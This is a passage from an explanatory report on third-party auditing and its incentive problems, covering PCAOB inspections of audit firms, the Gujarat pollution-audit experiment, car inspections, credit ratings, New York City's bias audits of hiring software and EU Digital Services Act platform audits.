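| BDO | 86 | 60 | 34 |
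| Grant Thornton | 54 | 48 | 33 |

According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, the Big Four's combined rate was 12 per cent in 2020, 16 per cent in 2021 and 26 per cent in both 2022 and 2023. It then fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Across all inspected firms, the rate fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 39 per cent in 2024, according to a PCAOB release.

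The rate fell so steeply in 2025 that some observers doubt the result. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the chance that luck explains the Big Four's improvement since 2024 at 1 in 14,000. The calculation treats the inspected audits as random samples, but inspectors choose most of them by risk, so a change in how they chose could also have lowered the rate.

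The post discusses whether the regulator became more lenient. Firms can ask the board to remove findings from a draft report and can then appeal to the SEC, both in private. In 2025 the board dated all four reports the same day, but in 2026 the dates were spread over nine weeks. This might mean that some firms had contested their findings, though the post describes this as speculation. The board's new chairman took office in February 2026, so he did not direct the 2025 inspections, but he was in office when the board approved the reports.

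Other evidence is mixed. In October 2026 PCAOB staff reported continued improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). But in a survey by an international group of audit regulators, the share of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding rose slightly in 2025, continuing an increase since 2022 (Accounting Today, *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*). The survey covers the Big Four's global networks, although national regulators select and judge audits differently. The profession's own Center for Audit Quality cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that findings are not a comprehensive measure of a firm's quality.

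### The PCAOB's standing in 2026

In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the protections Congress had given PCAOB members against dismissal were unconstitutionally strong, but it left the board in place and allowed the SEC to remove members at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate dropped that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut the board's budget and required it to reduce staff. The law still requires the PCAOB to inspect auditors and publish the results. The Columbia post quotes a law firm telling auditors that there has never been a better time to challenge inspection findings.

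The SEC and PCAOB also brought fewer actions against auditors in 2025, together bringing 39, down from 58 in 2024, and the penalties fell by 66 per cent to $17.9 million (The Brattle Group, *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025*, 2026). In August 2026 the PCAOB announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

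The board has also reconsidered its supervision of the firms' quality controls. Rules from 2024 would have required the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate these controls. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping this requirement (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved an amended version of the quality control standard in November, effective 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

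### Do larger firms audit better?

Large firms seem to do better in inspections. In 2025 inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8 per cent of the Big Four's inspected audits and about 34 per cent of those by BDO and Grant Thornton. The year before, eight mid-sized firms had problems in about half of their inspected audits on average, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

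But size cannot explain all the differences. In 2023 EY's rate of 37 per cent was closer to Grant Thornton's 54 than to PwC's 18, although EY and PwC are both among the largest firms. EY's rate then fell to 5 per cent in two years, while it was still one of the largest.

Researchers have also looked for signs of manipulation in clients' accounts. A company's profit differs from the cash it receives partly because of adjustments based on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Researchers predict a normal level for these adjustments from a company's sales and equipment, and treat the rest as a rough measure of how much managers have influenced the figures. In 1998 Connie Becker and colleagues found that these unexplained adjustments raised reported profits more at clients of smaller auditors than at clients of the six largest, by 1.5 to 2.1 per cent of assets.

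The difference may come from the clients instead of the auditors. If one auditor has large clients with well-staffed accounting departments, and an equally careful auditor has small clients with one overworked bookkeeper each, the second auditor's clients will have worse accounts. Large companies mostly choose the Big Four, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of the auditor from the effect of the client.

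In 2011 Alastair Lawrence, Miguel Minutti-Meza and Ping Zhang compared Big Four clients with clients of other audit firms, matched on characteristics such as size and profitability. The differences in their measures of audit quality largely disappeared. Mark DeFond, David Erkens and Jieying Zhang replied in 2017 that this result depends on how researchers do the matching. They tried 3,000 versions and found an advantage for the Big Four in most of them. The advantage is probably real, but smaller than the raw figures suggest. Audit quality may also depend on the office as well as the firm. In 2009 Jere Francis and Michael Yu found that clients of larger Big Four offices showed fewer signs of aggressive accounting than clients of smaller offices of the same firms.

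None of these studies can show whether the largest companies need a Big Four auditor. Researchers have to compare each Big Four client with a similar company that uses a smaller firm, and almost no company the size of a global bank does.

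## Pollution audits in Gujarat and the question of who pays

An audit can fail because there is no agreed way to do the test, or because the auditor earns more by reporting a false result. New markets often have both problems, so it is hard to tell how much harm each does. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had only the incentive problem. They had standard sampling methods and legal limits to compare the samples with, but still reported false readings on a large scale.

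### Audits that the plant bought

India passed its pollution laws between 1974 and 1986, and state boards enforce them. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court thought the state board's inspections had failed, so it ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. Gujarat had pollution limits before it had these auditors, whereas boiler inspectors worked for decades without a common code.

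An auditor was supposed to visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sample its wastewater and boiler fumes, and send a report in a fixed format to the plant and the board. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The court tried to limit this conflict of interest by requiring auditors to have technical degrees and renew their certificates every two years, and they could lose certification for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, but the plant also chose the replacement, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect other clients.

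Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors competed hard on price. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800). Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the samples. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the board gave them only a cursory look.

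### Changing who chose and paid

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the board in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They listed 633 plants that seemed to need an audit and randomly chose half for a new arrangement. They then removed plants that turned out to be exempt, using the same rules for both halves. This left 473 plants, 233 under the new arrangement and 240 under the old one.

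The researchers assigned an auditor at random to each of the 233 plants, and the plant had to accept it. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit. They also sent engineering college staff, unannounced, to re-test a random fifth of the auditors' readings. The staff measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same procedures, typically ten days after the auditor. The colleges could not audit plants of this class, so they did not compete for the auditors' clients.

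In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they divided the difference between the auditor's reading and the re-test by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely re-test readings varied. For example, the limit for biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that microbes use up in breaking down waste, was 30 milligrams per litre. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, re-tests averaged 191 with a standard deviation of 203, so an auditor who reported 30 when the re-test showed 191 would be about 0.8 standard deviations too low. The researchers averaged these scores over the pollutants and paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

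Near the end of the second year, the same colleges re-tested some of the plants under the old arrangement. The auditors did not know this might happen, and the board did not receive the results. The researchers chose some of these plants to cover auditors who worked under both arrangements, so the re-tested plants were not a random sample of the 240.

### False readings and cleaner water

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported about 84 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but the re-tests found only about 56 per cent within it. About 29 in every 100 readings were false passes.

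The false readings also clustered just below the legal limit. For suspended particles in boiler fumes, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Re-tests found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. A reading just under the limit satisfies the rule without looking suspiciously good. Auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, probably because inventing a reading was cheaper than taking one.

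The new arrangement reduced false passes by about 23 per 100 readings, a fall of roughly 80 per cent. Some false reporting remained, as auditors still placed 39 per cent of the plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-tests.

The audit firms already knew how to measure pollution, and the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the new scheme. Nine firms worked under both arrangements in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new arrangement than under the old one.

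About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions again and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at the others. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For biochemical oxygen demand, a fall of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit. The difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

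A few very dirty plants under the old arrangement account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the overall fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, perhaps because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. When the board's own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases. It did so in over 70 per cent of cases when the reading was more than ten times the limit. An honest audit therefore gave plants just over the limit little reason to clean up.

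Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. These figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does and include only part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### Which change mattered

Random assignment, the higher fee from a common pool and the re-tests began together at the same plants, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately.

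They argue that each change needed the others to work. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no re-tests could keep the extra money or return some of it to the plant. With re-tests alone, plants could still look for lenient auditors. Random assignment alone might leave the fee too low to cover the sampling. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

Accuracy payments started a year later than the other changes, which gives some separate evidence of their effect. Reported pollution under the new arrangement had been falling each season, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the payments began. There was no such jump under the old arrangement. But all the auditors in the scheme became eligible at once, so something else that changed for them at the start of the second year could have contributed.

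The evidence that re-testing works on its own is weaker. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported more accurately after the colleges had recently re-tested one of their other clients, perhaps because they realised that any client could be re-tested. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The experiment also could not show how a levy on the plants would work, because the researchers raised the pool of money for the study. A levy should preserve the auditors' independence if the fee does not depend on the verdict, but plants might resist paying for audits they can't influence. The researchers warn that the colleges might start colluding with auditors if the scheme ran longer.

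### Garages that pass more cars

Low pay may not fully explain why Gujarat's auditors, who competed on price, cheated. Car inspections in New York State show that inspectors can also compete on leniency when rules limit price competition.

Drivers in New York State take their cars to private garages for a compulsory exhaust test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests by more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The paper argues that the problem is worse where rules restrict price competition, because garages that cannot offer a lower price can still attract customers by making the test easier to pass.

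The study relies on existing differences between garages, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat experiment. But drivers in California seem to behave similarly. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that they were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

An inspector can cheat even when a machine does the measuring. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* describes inspectors who retest a borderline car until it seems to pass, test a cleaner car in its place, or divert the exhaust away from the equipment. Some may skip the test altogether. Automotive Fleet (2011) reported that investigators arrested four New York City inspectors and accused them of issuing more than 7,000 false certificates for cars they had never tested.

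Pierce and Snyder also counted 27 American states that license competing private firms to inspect cars and 11 that run the inspections themselves. A state-run station has no customers to lose if it fails a car, though its staff could still take bribes.

### Credit ratings with a third competitor

Credit rating agencies have no test as exact as an exhaust reading, and it may take years to learn that a rating was wrong. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until Fitch Ratings became a serious competitor. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, though its share grew much faster in some industries than in others.

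Becker and Milbourn (2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*) used these differences to study how Moody's and Standard & Poor's responded. When Fitch's share of an industry rose by about 14 percentage points, the two older agencies' ratings rose by an average of 0.19 steps, which is like raising one firm in five by a single step, such as from A− to A. When they adjusted for each firm's finances and other lasting differences, the effect was closer to one firm in nine and the evidence was weaker.

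The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch had a small share, firms that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely, in one version of the analysis.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly every publicly issued corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so the inflation did not come from firms hiding bad ratings. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition probably reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation. In the models of certification, the same mechanism makes a small auditor easier to corrupt.

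Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect, and perhaps on whether it exists. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), by Bae, Kang and Wang, used the same measure of competition, controlled for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covered government ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller rival, did.

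Competition can also improve the work of people who assess companies, as Hong and Kacperczyk found in a study of stock analysts that Becker and Milbourn cite. The institutional investors who use the analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly and can soon check the analysts' short-term predictions. Competition may therefore do less harm when the people who rely on a judgement pay for it and can tell whether it was right.

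Before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Becker and Milbourn explain that the agencies could not rate these securities from public information, so a bank could avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding the data.

### Who else could choose and pay

Investors once paid for credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn note that rating agencies switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, as the spread of cheap photocopying made it harder to stop subscribers from sharing the ratings.

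The people who rely on a rating may not want it to be accurate either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. Similarly, a hospital might not welcome an auditor's finding that it should stop using an AI system.

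A regulator can avoid both problems by assigning auditors and paying them from a pool, but this is rare. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market for third-party audits in which the audited company did not hire its own auditor. The closest case among boilers was the American steamboat law of 1852, under which the government paid the inspectors, but they were public officials.

The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that random assignment would remove the competition meant to encourage AI auditors to invent better tests, because auditors would receive clients whatever they did. But in Gujarat the more accurate auditors earned 50 per cent more per audit than the least accurate, without any plant choosing them. A regulator could reward good AI auditors in the same way, or assign them more clients, if it could tell which ones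 were good.

### What a re-test needs

In Gujarat, both the pay for accuracy and the threat of losing future work for false reports depended on re-tests. If each report has a one-in-five chance of being re-tested, an auditor who files ten false ones has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) that at least one will be re-tested. A regulator can therefore catch habitual cheats without repeating most of the audits.

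This worked because the colleges measured the same thing in the same way. Even so, a plant's emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proved little. The researchers could identify dishonest reporting because they compared many readings of several pollutants against a fixed limit.

A regulator that re-tested AI systems to check today's audits would have trouble interpreting a mismatch. Two honest auditors can reach opposite verdicts on a chatbot by chance, and the developer may have updated it in the ten days between the two tests. An auditor who was paid to overlook problems could use either explanation to excuse a false report.

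Regulators could assign AI auditors and pool their fees before anyone agrees on a testing method. This would at least stop developers from choosing lenient auditors. But regulators would be unable to check the auditors' work, and Duflo and colleagues expected unchecked auditors on a flat fee to keep the money without doing the work.

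## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's auditors of hiring software depend on the companies that hire them, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did, but they have only part of a method, while Gujarat's auditors had a sound one and good reasons to ignore it. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to buy an independent audit of some automated hiring tools every year. The city prescribed a formula but left auditors to choose much of the data. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The law took effect five months before the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors was launched.

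### A formula without a pass mark

The City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) was the third version of rules that employers, software vendors and campaigners had argued over for more than six months. The rules cover software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates, but only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

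For a tool that chooses which applicants to interview, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. In the city's example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48 per cent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 per cent). The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio, which is 1.00 for men and 0.979 for women. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

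Other tools give each applicant a score. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants, which may reveal little about who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, women get interviews a quarter as often as men. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues criticise the measure in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) because employers set their own cut-off scores.

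Employers must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of their websites, including the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. They must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The penalty for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. American regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, but the law doesn't mention it. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The law's supporters hoped that job seekers would avoid biased employers and that bad publicity would push vendors to improve their tools.

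### Whose applicants the auditor counts

The rules let an auditor combine the records of several employers that use the same tool. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on the combined audit only if it gives the auditor its own records.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 (women) |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.80 (men) |
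| Both together | 90 of 200 (45%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.89 (women) |

Employer A can correctly publish either 0.60, the ratio from its own data, or 0.89, the ratio from its data combined with B's. A woman applying to A who reads 0.89 would not guess that the software selects women there three fifths as often as men. The combined ratio also depends on how many applicants each employer has. If B had ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, men would be selected 0.85 times as often as women in the combined data.

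Pooling employers' data makes sense because a single employer may have too few applicants for its figures to mean much. In the city's example, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, giving them an impact ratio of 0.79, just under four fifths. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as these women do, but the auditor must explain the omission and still publish the group's numbers.

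The law also lets auditors exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the exclusion (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). The rules leave them to decide how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence.

A client can therefore look for an auditor who will make favourable choices within the rules, without needing one who will falsify figures. One auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that a firm acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but that their own firm would never do this. Nobody has measured how often employers in New York shop for auditors in this way.

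### Who did the audits

The rules bar auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and those who work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, who needs no licence or training. According to Groves and colleagues, employers did some early audits internally, on the theory that another department counted as independent. The final rules exclude that.

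Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024, after sending 42 invitations. Some firms that had published audits declined, so the interviews may miss part of the trade. The auditors' backgrounds included social statistics, software engineering, human resources, occupational psychology and law. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others prepared companies for an audit, advised them on fixing problems or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. A few refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should not give advice.

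Two interviewees said that broader consulting on responsible AI paid better than audits, which a client buys once a year at most. The audit calculation is simple enough to automate, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a tool that the audit firm Eticas.ai built to do so. In 2002, Congress limited how accounting firms could combine auditing with consulting, but several interviewees defended closer contact with clients. One said that working with a client on its data made a better audit possible.

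Getting the data was often the hardest part of an audit. The law binds the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records and may not want to release them. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex, and one assumed that half were women because about half of Americans are. Groves and colleagues also heard that auditors often guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the researchers say the rules forbid.

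Gerchick and colleagues had found 11 auditors by early November 2024. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20 per cent of the 44 reports, and BABL AI produced 16 per cent. If the other eight firms had shared the rest equally, the market would score about 1,300 on the index that GAO used for accounting firms, close to the score for eight equal firms. An uneven split would raise the score. With so few reports, two or three clients could change the auditors' ranking. The large management consultancies that offered AI audits under other laws were not doing New York City's bias audits when Groves and colleagues did their interviews.

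It is hard to tell how many of these auditors will last. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but only 13 with a successor in 2024, although the law requires an audit every year. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, and others may have published a report that the researchers didn't find. Almost all of the 13 successors came from the same auditor as the year before. Those employers may have liked the auditor's work or its results, or found it cheaper not to change. DCI was still offering the audits after the state reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025, but there appears to be no published count of auditors since November 2024.

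### Why so few employers published

Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported finding only five companies' results. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look through employers' websites as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each search. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit, 13 had published a notice to candidates, and 11 had published both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

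That is a publication rate of about 5 per cent, which doesn't show how many employers complied with the law. If the researchers found no audit, the employer might not use such software, might use it in a way the law doesn't cover, might have put the report somewhere hard to find, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is less informative about shops and warehouses. It also included employers whose audits the researchers had already found, which may have raised the rate.

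Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Many may be right. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that an employer can properly consider itself not covered by the law if human managers play the main part in the decision. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using identical software does not.

This narrow scope has some justification, because a program that contributes a small part of a manager's decision can do less harm than one that rejects people by itself, and auditing every program would be expensive. But whether the law covers a program depends on how managers use its score, which applicants can't see and the employer describes. Interviewees who knew how the rules were drafted told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. In public comments, vendors called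 the law too broad and onerous, while campaigners warned that employers would use the definition to avoid the law.

An employer may also have a financial reason not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, although the law is unclear about how to count violations. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 might help somebody bring one. The employers that publish are therefore likely to have better results than those that don't.

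### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours over 18 months collecting 44 reports, which contained 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool and one type of job. Audits were available for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, but such software doesn't always make recommendations, so the difference overstates the number of missing audits.

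The results look better when counted by ratio than by audit. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios, or about 2 per cent, were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger collection, found that 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit may report more than twenty ratios, so a few low ones can affect many audits. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, where some groups are very small, and none came from comparing men and women alone.

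Auditors applied the formula differently. The rules require them to divide each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54 per cent of the audits included a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. When a small group has the highest selection rate, leaving it out changes every other group's ratio. Some reports also listed selection rates that did not match the applicant numbers in the same table.

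Missing data on race and sex add to the uncertainty. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in a few audits this information was missing for most applicants. Suppose a tool selected 45 per cent of men and 40 of the 100 women in the data, while another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 27 per cent (40 of 150). If it selected them all, the rate would be 60 per cent (90 of 150). The women's rate divided by the men's could therefore be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.33.

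Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Both figures are limits on what might be true and do not show that the tools discriminated.

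About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to be about equal across groups, however the tool scores real people. Other test data produced exactly equal selection rates for all groups.

Pooling also made some reports hard to interpret. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some results. The rules may permit this, and the researchers could not determine why the results overlapped. A job seeker reading one of these reports could not tell how many of the applicants had applied to that employer.

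There was no official pass mark, so some auditors invented their own. One firm declared that tools had "passed" various standards, even when it had no race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm failed a tool on anything. This is weak evidence that the auditor was lenient, because clients with bad results may not have published them, but it does show that applicants learn little from the word "passed".

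### The city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

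The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies against the same rules and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The 17 are only potential violations, and the difference may partly reflect carelessness by the department, which had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

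Anyone can check the arithmetic in a published audit report, but only someone with the applicants' records can check the counts behind it. The colleges in Gujarat could take their own samples from a chimney, whereas a regulator in New York would have to get the records from the employer or the vendor. It is also unclear how freely the city can look for violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, report that the Comptroller thought it could.

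The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult technical experts, monitor whether audits are done every year and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

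Many of the auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues criticised the law but supported its aim. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly, and said that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better". Another said the audits had made clients document their AI systems and discuss them with staff. The publication rule also gives some support to this defence of the law, because if the reports had stayed confidential, nobody outside the firms would have known that auditors calculated impact ratios differently or tested tools with random numbers.

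Lawmakers have since acted on what they learned. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) ordered research into how automated employment tools affect employees. Fisher Phillips describes proposals in the state legislature that would cover tools even when managers make the final decision, and would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

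## Audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

New York City told its auditors what to calculate but not what counted as a pass. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors even less guidance. They must judge whether the largest online platforms comply with dozens of legal duties, some as broad as taking "reasonable" measures against risks to society, and they choose their own methods for doing so. The penalties are also much larger than New York's. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

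### What the law settles

The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates these services and enforces the rules against them (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It designated 19 in 2023, including Google Search, Facebook, Zalando and Booking.com, and later added others.

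Article 37 requires each large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers, among other things, how the platform handles reports of illegal content, labels advertisements and designs the algorithms that recommend content to users. Articles 34 and 35 also require platforms to assess the "systemic risks" their services create, such as harm to elections or public health, and to take effective steps to reduce them.

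Article 37(3) of the Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, bars a firm from auditing a platform if it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit. The Act also bars fees that depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. As in Gujarat, the audited company chooses the auditor.

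The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detail on how auditors are selected, get access to information, choose methods and write reports. The auditor gives a conclusion on each duty, which may be "positive", "positive with comments" (the platform complies but should improve something) or "negative". If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for completing them. The platform then publishes the report with a reply that gives its reasons for rejecting any recommendations.

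The regulation does not say how many complaints an auditor should sample, or what share of them a platform may mishandle. Holistic AI, the firm that audited Wikipedia, notes that auditors may adapt the audit to the service and its risks. They also use benchmarks that the platform supplies. For example, the DSA requires platforms to decide users' complaints "without undue delay", which Facebook defined as 72 hours. A platform that promises an answer in 72 hours and takes 60 may therefore pass, while a faster one that promises 24 and takes 30 may fail.

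### Who did the audits

The 19 services published their first audit reports in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them, and PwC, the other Big Four firm, wrote none. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, which also audits hiring software in New York, audited Wikipedia.

| Service | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps, Play, Search and Shopping, YouTube | EY | EY | – |
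| Facebook, Instagram | EY | EY | – |
| Apple App Store, Pinterest, Snapchat | EY | EY | – |
| Bing, LinkedIn, Booking.com, Zalando | Deloitte | Deloitte | – |
| Amazon | KPMG | KPMG | – |
| TikTok | KPMG | KPMG | KPMG |
| AliExpress | KPMG | new auditor | FTI |
| Wikipedia | Holistic AI | Holistic AI | – |
| X | FTI | BDO | – |
| Pornhub | not yet due | FTI | FTI |
| Shein | not yet due | – | Deloitte |
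| Stripchat, XVideos | not yet due | – | – |
| Temu, XNXX | not yet due | no report by December | – |

The 2025 column relies on Albert's (2025) finding, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, that only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The 2026 names come from Scott and Jahangir (2026), *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, published on 1 December, when some of that year's reports were not yet out. According to that article, FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, which implies that FTI was also Pornhub's 2025 auditor. A dash marks an auditor that neither article names.

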